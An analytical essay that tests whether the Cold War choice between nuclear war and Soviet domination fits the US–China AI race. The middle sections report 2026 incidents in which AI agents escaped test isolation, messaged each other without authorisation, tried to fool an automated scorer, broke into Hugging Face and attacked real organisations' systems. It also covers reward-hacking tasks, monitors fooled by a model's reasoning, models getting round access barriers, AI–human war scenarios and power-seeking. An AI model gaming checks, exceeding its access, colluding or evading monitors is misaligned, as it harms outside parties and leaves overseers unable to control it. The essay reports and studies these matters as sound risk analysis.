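# Nuclear War or Soviet Domination: Where the Cold War Choice Fails as a Guide to the US–China AI Race

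## What was the Cold War choice, and who applies it to AI?

During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991, Western governments had to weigh two dangers. A nuclear war could kill most of the people in the countries that fought it. Soviet domination, meaning lasting Soviet power to impose Moscow's will on the West, could end political freedom there. Steps against one danger seemed to make the other more likely. Nuclear weapons helped to hold the Soviet Union back, but as long as both sides kept them, both might use them. If the West gave up its weapons, a two-sided nuclear war would be impossible, but the Soviet Union might dominate the West. Strategists and philosophers argued over this trade-off for four decades.

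Some people now reason about artificial intelligence in the same way. They replace nuclear war with a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and they usually replace Soviet domination with Chinese domination. A country that slows down to make its AI systems safer may fall behind its rival, but if it hurries, it may build something it cannot control. Whether the Cold War choice is a useful guide here depends on how alike the two situations are.

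### Russell's answer, and his second thoughts

People who used the slogan "better dead than red", red being the colour of communism, meant that nuclear war, or at least the risk of it, was preferable to life under Soviet rule. Their opponents reversed the slogan to "better red than dead". The philosopher McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, thought that most people's views on nuclear weapons followed from whether they feared nuclear war or Soviet domination more. Each camp then tried to increase people's fear of one and reduce their fear of the other, so opponents of the weapons described the effects of a nuclear war while supporters described the evils of Soviet communism.

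Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and for much of his life a campaigner for peace, gave the "dead" answer in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. As Lackey (1984) recounts in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, he wrote in a popular magazine that he would "prefer all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government with "the evil characteristics of the Nazis". That sentence did not name the Soviet Union, but the rest of the article makes clear that he meant it. He wanted a new confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join, and he held that if it refused after time for reflection, the others would be justified in going to war.

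Over the next three years Russell repeated the call and strengthened his argument for it. He reasoned that if the Soviet Union built its own atomic bombs, a war in which both sides used them was likely sooner or later. A small one-sided war now would do less harm than an immense two-sided war later, so if those were the only alternatives, it was better to fight at once. This is an argument for preventive attack, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

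Lackey calls Russell's choice between a one-sided nuclear war and worldwide rule by the Kremlin a false dilemma, and thinks Russell also had his facts wrong. The United States had only two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. The Harmon report, an American military study of 1949, concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. When American bombers staged a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, none completed its mission as planned. Lackey reckons that a preventive war that year would have massacred Russian civilians and then brought Soviet troops into all of continental Western Europe, so Russell would have got both the war he accepted and the Soviet expansion he hoped it would prevent. The size of the stockpile was a closely kept secret. But when an audience member asked Russell in November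 1948 why he expected such a war to be short and victorious, he replied that some people who knew had told him so.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so a one-sided nuclear war was no longer possible. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. On Christmas Eve that year, Russell said on the radio that nothing could matter more than preventing a war with such weapons. By 1959 he was arguing that nuclear war could serve no goal of policy, and that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whether or not anyone else did. Yet in an interview that same year he confirmed that he would have been ready to carry out his threat in the 1940s, and added that the bombs of that time were not nearly as bad as modern ones. This suggests that he was still weighing two evils in much the same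 way, but that one of them, nuclear war, had become far worse.

### A smaller chance of a greater harm

In 1945, Russell was asking whether to start a war. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Lackey attributes this mainly to submarines. Neither side could now hope to win by shooting first, because each could destroy the other even after being struck. Strategists called this condition mutual assured destruction. The question for the West became whether to continue risking war to keep the Soviet Union in check.

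In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) set out the argument as he taught it to his philosophy students at Dartmouth College. Most of them thought that an all-out nuclear war would be worse for most people in the world than Soviet domination. That seems to settle the matter in favour of disarmament, since a two-sided nuclear war is impossible if one side has no nuclear weapons. Defenders of the deterrent replied that all-out war was very unlikely while the West kept its weapons, and that disarmament would create a much greater risk of Soviet domination. If they were right, the West had to choose between a smaller chance of a greater harm and a larger chance of a lesser one.

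A person could sincerely believe it better to be red than dead and still want to keep the bomb, because the choice also depends on how much worse one outcome is than the other and how far each policy would change the chance of each. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination and that disarming would cut the chance of war from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Disarming is then the better policy only if it raises the chance of domination by less than 20 percentage points, ten times the reduction in the chance of war. McMahan makes the general point that the greater the relative importance of preventing nuclear war, the larger the increase in the probability of Soviet domination one should accept for a given cut in the probability of war.

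Nobody knew the true numbers, and Sinnott-Armstrong admits that every principle philosophers had proposed for deciding without them was controversial. People on the other side disputed the inputs. Some thought the Soviet leaders were paranoid, not expansionist, which would make domination unlikely even after disarmament. Some counted the harm a nuclear war would do to people not yet born.

The slogan leaves out all of this. Sinnott-Armstrong calls it ambiguous, and McMahan distinguishes several readings. "Better" might mean better for me, in which case the speaker is saying only whether they would find life under Soviet rule worth living. It might also mean better for my country, or better for everyone, including future generations and people in countries that took no part in the war. McMahan thinks only this widest reading can support a serious argument about policy. He also cautions that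 no policy a Western government could actually choose presented it with a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. Governments chose among arsenals, treaties and defence plans, each of which changed the probabilities of both outcomes by amounts that people could only guess.

### How the argument reached AI

The AI version of the choice involves superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, though several companies are trying. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable system can find ways to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whichever state built it.

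In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, relate the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to the AI race. They write that the slogan implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If several powers took that gamble at once, they add, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

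The gamble Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind is letting AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, each generation designing the next, in the hope of reaching superintelligence before anyone else does. They compare the double-digit figure with one from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, whose scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Ten per cent, the lowest double-digit risk, is more than 30,000 times as high.

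Hendrycks and colleagues describe this reasoning to warn against it, and propose instead that states deter one another from reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them. They also do not show that any official has accepted such odds. But people in the industry do now state risks of that size. In a September 2026 post reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. That is one man's judgement, and nobody has a way to measure the risk. It still matters for the comparison with the Cold War. Defenders of the nuclear deterrent could say that they were running a very low risk of the greater harm, but anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate and still wants to race has to defend a risk that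 is not low.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the same passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They identify three dangers in an AI race. A country may lose the race, or the race may start a war, and both of these dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third danger, which has no precedent, is that humanity loses control of its future to agents far more intelligent than itself.

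### The case for winning

Others have borrowed Cold War language to argue for going faster. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the American venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) dismissed public alarm about AI as a moral panic. Fortune (2023) reported that he closed the essay by pitting the West against China and calling for American and Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance". He ended that argument with "We win, they lose", the phrase Ronald Reagan used to sum up his aim in the contest with the Soviet Union.

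President Donald Trump has made a similar claim several times in 2026. On 23 July, he said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026). In Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the same post, quoted by RedState, he also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it.

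People who sincerely said "better dead than red" accepted that nuclear war might really kill them. Andreessen and Trump differ from them because both dismiss the comparable danger from AI. The summary of Andreessen's essay on his firm's website, a16z, opens by denying that AI will kill us all, then names the failure to pursue dominance as the considerable threat. Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). His vice president, JD Vance, was more guarded and told reporters that the administration wanted to be "thoughtful about the risk", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

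There are two disagreements here, and they call for different evidence. The first is with people who think the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. They see no dilemma, and only evidence about AI systems themselves could create one. The second is with people who take both that risk and Chinese dominance seriously and still want the United States ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would allow time for safety work. The quality of the Cold War comparison matters most to this second group, because they are making a Cold War argument.

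### Learning from a comparison that does not fit

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly draw on nuclear history to think about AI. She sorts them by the problem they address: how societies first try to govern a transformative technology, how rival states manage the risks to international security, what international institutions and agreements might look like, and how a government should regulate safety at home. The choice between catastrophe and domination is not one of her headings, although she covers *Superintelligence Strategy*.

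A common complaint about this literature is that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for one to teach us about the other. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences matter more than the similarities. They point out that nuclear programmes separate peaceful from military work fairly clearly, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private firms also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two.

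Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. She finds that scholars use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two cases to match closely. It gives them a vocabulary for describing rivalry and deterrence, and for saying precisely where AI differs. They also use it to make bold proposals respectable, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. Finally, they look to it for warnings, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. Her example is the frequent proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics of this proposal have explained why inspectors who can track uranium would struggle with software, and several researchers have concluded that governments should monitor computer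 chips instead.

Her sample probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so she was unlikely to include writers who had looked at nuclear history and found no lessons for AI. She also repeats a warning from two of the scholars she reviewed that nuclear history is a single case. But her main point stands, and it suggests handling the Cold War choice by finding where it breaks down when applied to AI and asking whether each breakdown favours restraint or speed.

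Klyman and Piliero focus mostly on how the technology spreads and who holds it, but four other differences matter more for the choice between catastrophe and domination. Nuclear weapons were dangerous mostly if used, and a government could build and store them without ever firing them, whereas a superintelligence might escape control while its developers were still building or testing it. An AI system, unlike a warhead, can act on aims that its developers never intended. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or dominate every rival, was mostly out of reach in the nuclear age, but some strategists expect superintelligence to make one possible. Finally, the winner of a nuclear arms race would at least have commanded its own arsenal, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could defeat the country that built it as well as the country that lost the race.

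## Does the danger come from using AI or from building it?

A government could build thousands of nuclear warheads and keep them for decades, and a nuclear catastrophe would follow only if someone fired them. An AI system can do harm while its developers are still training or testing it. They train a modern system by having it attempt an enormous number of tasks and adjusting it based on the results, and they test it on more tasks. Many of these tasks require the system to write and run software, so it is acting on real computers months before any customer can use it.

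Nuclear rivals could match each other's arsenals and still avoid catastrophe. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 60,000 warheads between them, and neither ever fired one at the other. Each government could build a weapon and keep deciding not to fire it. With AI, the danger may come from training the system, which a country has to do to match its rival's best one. A later decision not to use the system would then come too late to avoid the danger.

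Suppose, for illustration, that each major training run carries an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country that completes thirty runs then faces a 26 per cent chance that at least one causes a catastrophe. If its rival also completes thirty, the chance rises to 45 per cent, even if neither country uses its systems against the other. The real risk per run would not stay constant. It might fall as developers learned from each run, or rise if more capable systems were harder to contain. Nuclear deterrence also carried a cumulative risk, and Rendall and colleagues think it is almost certain to fail in the long run. But that risk grew with each year that weapons stood ready to fire, whereas the risk from AI development grows with each new system, and a race produces new systems faster.

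### Nuclear dangers short of war

Nuclear weapons were dangerous even before anyone used them in war. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had to consider whether their first test might itself cause a catastrophe. In 1942 one of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

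Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even on assumptions that made ignition more likely than they believed it was, the loss was always greater. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs of the time could produce across a large enough volume of air. They admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended more work.

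Physicists once faced a danger that lay in building and testing nuclear weapons, and they could rule it out on paper. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the limits of what a new system will be able to do or how it will behave, so they find out largely by running it.

Calculations could also be wrong, even when experts made them in peacetime. The American hydrogen bomb test that so alarmed Russell in 1954 was Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that the main kind of lithium in its fuel would add very little to the explosion, but it added a great deal. Radioactive fallout, the contaminated debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, reached inhabited islands, and the American authorities had to evacuate more than 200 Marshall Islanders. It also fell on a Japanese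 fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. But the amount of fuel in the bomb limited how large the error could be, so no mistake by the designers could have caused the test to end civilisation.

Between 1945 and 1980, nuclear states set off more than 500 explosions in the atmosphere, with a combined force of roughly 440 million tons of TNT. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests in Nevada alone would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer among Americans. Testing nuclear weapons did a great deal of harm, though far less than a nuclear war would have done.

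Storing and moving the weapons was also dangerous. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. As it fell, one of them went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

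The bomber was in the air because the United States kept some of its weapons aloft in case the Soviet Union attacked without warning. More generally, building arsenals made their use more likely. By 1967 the American stockpile had grown to about 31,000 warheads. More weapons on more aircraft, ships and missiles meant more opportunities for an accident or an unauthorised launch, and more forces that might react to a false alarm. A rival's growing arsenal could also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Building nuclear weapons was therefore dangerous too, but the distinction between building and use still matters. Almost every route from building warheads to mass death required finished weapons to explode, and for forty years governments prevented that while continuing to build.

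### Harm during training and testing in 2026

Before 2026, the case that developing AI is dangerous rested mostly on theory and small laboratory examples. Better evidence has come this year from several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own.

In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents escaped this isolation and broke into parts of its own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and that no customer had used.

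Researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to pass the test anyway. The attack grew out of an effort to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. It did not help them do so because, according to OpenAI, the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

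The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began, and OpenAI started shutting down the test runs. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

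The behaviour had begun during training runs. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised messages between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. It also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one run that contributed to the research model, so training seems to have strengthened the behaviour. We have only OpenAI's account of these earlier events, because METR and Redwood agreed to look mainly at 7 to 13 July.

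Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises meant to be simulations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a malicious program that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third.

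Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. One model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic initially found this encouraging. But when researchers re-ran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on attacking.

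Some evidence also suggests that haste makes training more dangerous. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 per cent of them. To see what such flaws could do, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its environment and attack outside systems, and none of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. Developers in a hurry have less time for such checks, so a race could raise the risk of each training run as well as the number of runs. Competition between American companies could have the same effect even without a Chinese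 rival.

OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then OpenAI had also been reviewing its agents' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

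An earlier pause came in August, when OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, it explained that building and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as their abilities increase. In a separate August post, OpenAI said that many training and testing jobs for Astra, then its forthcoming model, would stay on hold until they met stricter security requirements. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Two leading developers thus treated building AI as dangerous enough to interrupt, even at some disadvantage to themselves.

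None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. OpenAI could still shut down the runs and restrict access to the research model. The agents were not superintelligent, and they were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the METR and Redwood investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their efforts to mislead the scorer. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. The July attack and Anthropic's four incidents also arose in exercises very different from ordinary use, where the developers had told the models to attack computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

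A sceptic could fairly compare these events with Castle Bravo, as tests that went wrong and did limited harm to outsiders. The comparison is less reassuring for future systems. The fuel in the Bravo device limited the harm it could do, but the harm in July stayed small because the agents had narrow aims and limited abilities, and because OpenAI eventually noticed. A more capable system might not be limited in its aims or abilities, and might be harder to notice.

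### Can containment make development safe?

One reply is that developers can keep their systems contained until they are ready for release. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has since built monitors that block dangerous actions as they occur, and in its tests they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences before it resumed training in October. It says they found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them.

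Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere and moved their tests underground. They went on developing new weapons for decades with far less fallout. If AI companies can do something similar, by training their systems on computers with no connection to the outside world, states may be able to build powerful AI carefully and then decide separately whether to use it, as with nuclear weapons.

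On this view, wide deployment is the larger step. In a laboratory, a developer can end a test run. Once millions of people use a system, it runs on far more computers, some users will try to make it do harm, and businesses may depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off. A developer that publishes the model for download cannot recall the copies. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents over a few days, far fewer than could be at work in the economy.

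The record of containment so far is mixed. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had observed some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. They repaired the damage and let the tests resume, and agents escaped again within days. The exercise before the October restart also found new flaws that let agents escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed them. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on, but the reviewers have not verified this.

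Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the company's most worrying incident because the model's written claim to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a system might behave well in every contained test and badly outside. Underground nuclear testing was an easier problem, since engineers could estimate the size of an explosion and did not have to contain something that might search for a way out.

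The boundary between development and deployment is also less clear than this reply assumes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. A company may therefore be running its least safe version of a model before the public can use any version. Companies also use new models in their own research. The gamble that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about, in which AI systems design their own successors, could happen entirely inside a laboratory. A country could reach superintelligence that way without deploying anything to the public.

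Containment can probably keep the development of today's systems from causing a catastrophe, but it takes time. It took OpenAI two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and it took Anthropic a month in the spring and several more weeks in the summer. A country in a close race will be reluctant to spend that time, which is a reason to avoid close races. Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy American lead rests on the same point, but it works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety.

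Because building advanced AI is itself dangerous, one side can also achieve less by holding back than it could in the Cold War. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons then would at least have made a two-sided nuclear war impossible. A country that stopped training advanced AI would prevent accidents only in its own laboratories. Its rival might still lose control of a system, and the effects could cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, according to the broadcaster VOA. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. Unilateral restraint might still help if it made the rival feel less hurried, but only joint restraint would directly reduce the risk in both countries' laboratories.

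## What changes when the dangerous thing can act on its own?

Nuclear weapons had no aims of their own, but Cold War governments relied on machines to watch for attacks and pass on orders, and some of those machines failed badly. Whether losing control of AI would be the same kind of problem depends on the difference between automation, organisational error and agency. Automation means that a machine follows rules its designers fixed in advance. An organisational error happens when a machine's mistake reaches decision-makers who may act on it. Agency means pursuing an aim and adapting to obstacles. The Cold War had plenty of automation and error but almost no machines with agency. A homing torpedo could change course to follow a ship, but if it missed, it could not devise another way to sink it.

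### Automatic systems and false alarms

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear war with Perimeter, a system better known as the "dead hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using its sensors, and for contact with the military command in Moscow. If there had been explosions and contact with Moscow was lost, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

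Soviet planners also considered a version that needed no officers, and apparently rejected it. Even that version would have had no agency. It could have started a war if its sensors failed, but it could not have hidden a fault from its engineers or planned to stop them from switching it off.

AI could make such systems more tempting. Rendall and colleagues treat the dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might want to do so. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, disagrees. It responds to a King's College London study, in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, by arguing that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have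 the authority to launch. The commentary may well be right about launch decisions, but a misaligned AI would not need anyone to give it a place in the chain of command. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission.

The best-known false alarms of the Cold War were organisational errors. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer,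 told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The signals had been caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Both warning systems were wrong, but neither would have changed its reports to convince someone who doubted them. Petrov and the American officers could look for independent evidence without worrying that the faulty system had tampered with it. People who doubt an AI agent's report may not have that assurance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

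### Locks and threats

From the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that prevented them from detonating without the right code. The designers built these locks to withstand clever people, such as thieves and rogue officers. Unlike a warhead, which can't help a thief or learn from a failed attempt, an AI agent may itself try to get around the restrictions its developer places on it.

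OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's latest major model, includes a test of how often models try to get round barriers. Researchers gave models office tasks and placed a barrier in their way, such as an error message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs. Astra did so in 19 per cent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside safeguards that might have blocked many of the attempts. Even so, the designers of warhead locks never had to plan for a weapon that would itself look for a way round them.

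Deterrence also changes, because nuclear threats were aimed at people who wanted themselves and their countries to survive. A misaligned AI might not care about its own survival or any country's, and might have copies running in many places. A threat to shut it down might still influence it, since any system with an aim can lose the chance to achieve it. It could respond by obeying or by putting itself out of reach. Soviet leaders could put missiles out of reach in submarines, but not the Soviet population, so American threats remained effective.

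### Could humans and AI reach a bargain?

Humans and an AI system that wanted different things might still prefer a deal to a fight. Goldstein explores this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model from the study of war. Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect, on average, half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total. An equal split without a war would give each of them 50 per cent. In this model there is always some peaceful division that both sides prefer to war, provided they agree about who would probably win and trust each other to keep the deal.

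Goldstein doubts that humans and AI would meet these conditions. If each side in the example believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 56 per cent from a war, and no division can give both sides that much. Human rivals can usually estimate each other's strength from earlier wars and visible armies. But humans and AI have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from test scores. People may also be overconfident because they find it hard to imagine AI as an opponent.

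Humans and AI systems would find it hard to trust each other because AI systems are becoming more capable. Humans might fear that an AI would demand better terms once it was stronger, so they might attack while they could still win. The AI could expect this and strike first. Russell used similar reasoning when he argued for threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Goldstein argues that an off switch would be especially hard to bargain over because an AI that accepted one would give up some of the power it needed to enforce the rest of the deal.

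Rendall and colleagues describe this situation as a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety frighten the other. Both sides might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks writers on AI risk have mostly worried about systems that pursue an assigned objective in a harmful way, and have neglected the possibility that an AI might attack because it saw humans as a threat to its existence.

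Goldstein also worries that such a war would be hard to limit. During the Cold War, both superpowers had cities and civilians, so each could understand what the other wanted to protect and could threaten to respond in kind. They also recognized a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, and might run on computers inside human cities.

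The model applies only if an AI has aims that conflict with human ones and is powerful enough to be worth bargaining with, but not so powerful that it can ignore us. No current system meets that description. If one ever does, a race between states will probably have made the problem worse, because faster progress makes the shift in power more sudden and leaves less time to learn how strong the AI is. One of Goldstein's proposals, a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, would again call for joint restraint.

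### Would a capable system seek power?

The most common argument for expecting conflict starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal, so it does not depend on anyone building a hostile machine. An AI system whose goal is to cure a disease, win a game or make a company rich is more likely to succeed if it has money, computers and influence, and it will fail if someone shuts it down first. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to work by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and classes most of these useful things as forms of power. Self-preservation also counts, because a system that no longer exists has no power.

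*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that developers may by default create highly capable systems that are misaligned. Such systems could learn in training to seek power to achieve their goals, and might become strong enough to take control from humans. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

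Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, say the argument depends on certain assumptions, and critics have questioned most of them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that someone might doubt that such powerful systems are feasible soon, or that anyone able to build them would have a strong incentive to do so. He also cites Bales, who distinguishes several meanings of human disempowerment and questions whether the worst kinds would come about. These doubts compound because the argument needs every step to hold. If it has six steps and each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 12 per cent likely. Many people claim much more than that, but a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be an enormous risk.

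*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a deeper objection by distinguishing the claim that power would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to show, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. More money would help most people get what they want, but few rob banks to get it. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

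This objection refutes the claim that instrumental convergence alone proves that AI will try to take over, but it does not show that AI will be safe. Moral scruples and fear of prison restrain most people who want more money, and developers have to create similar restraints for AI. People disagree about whether they can.

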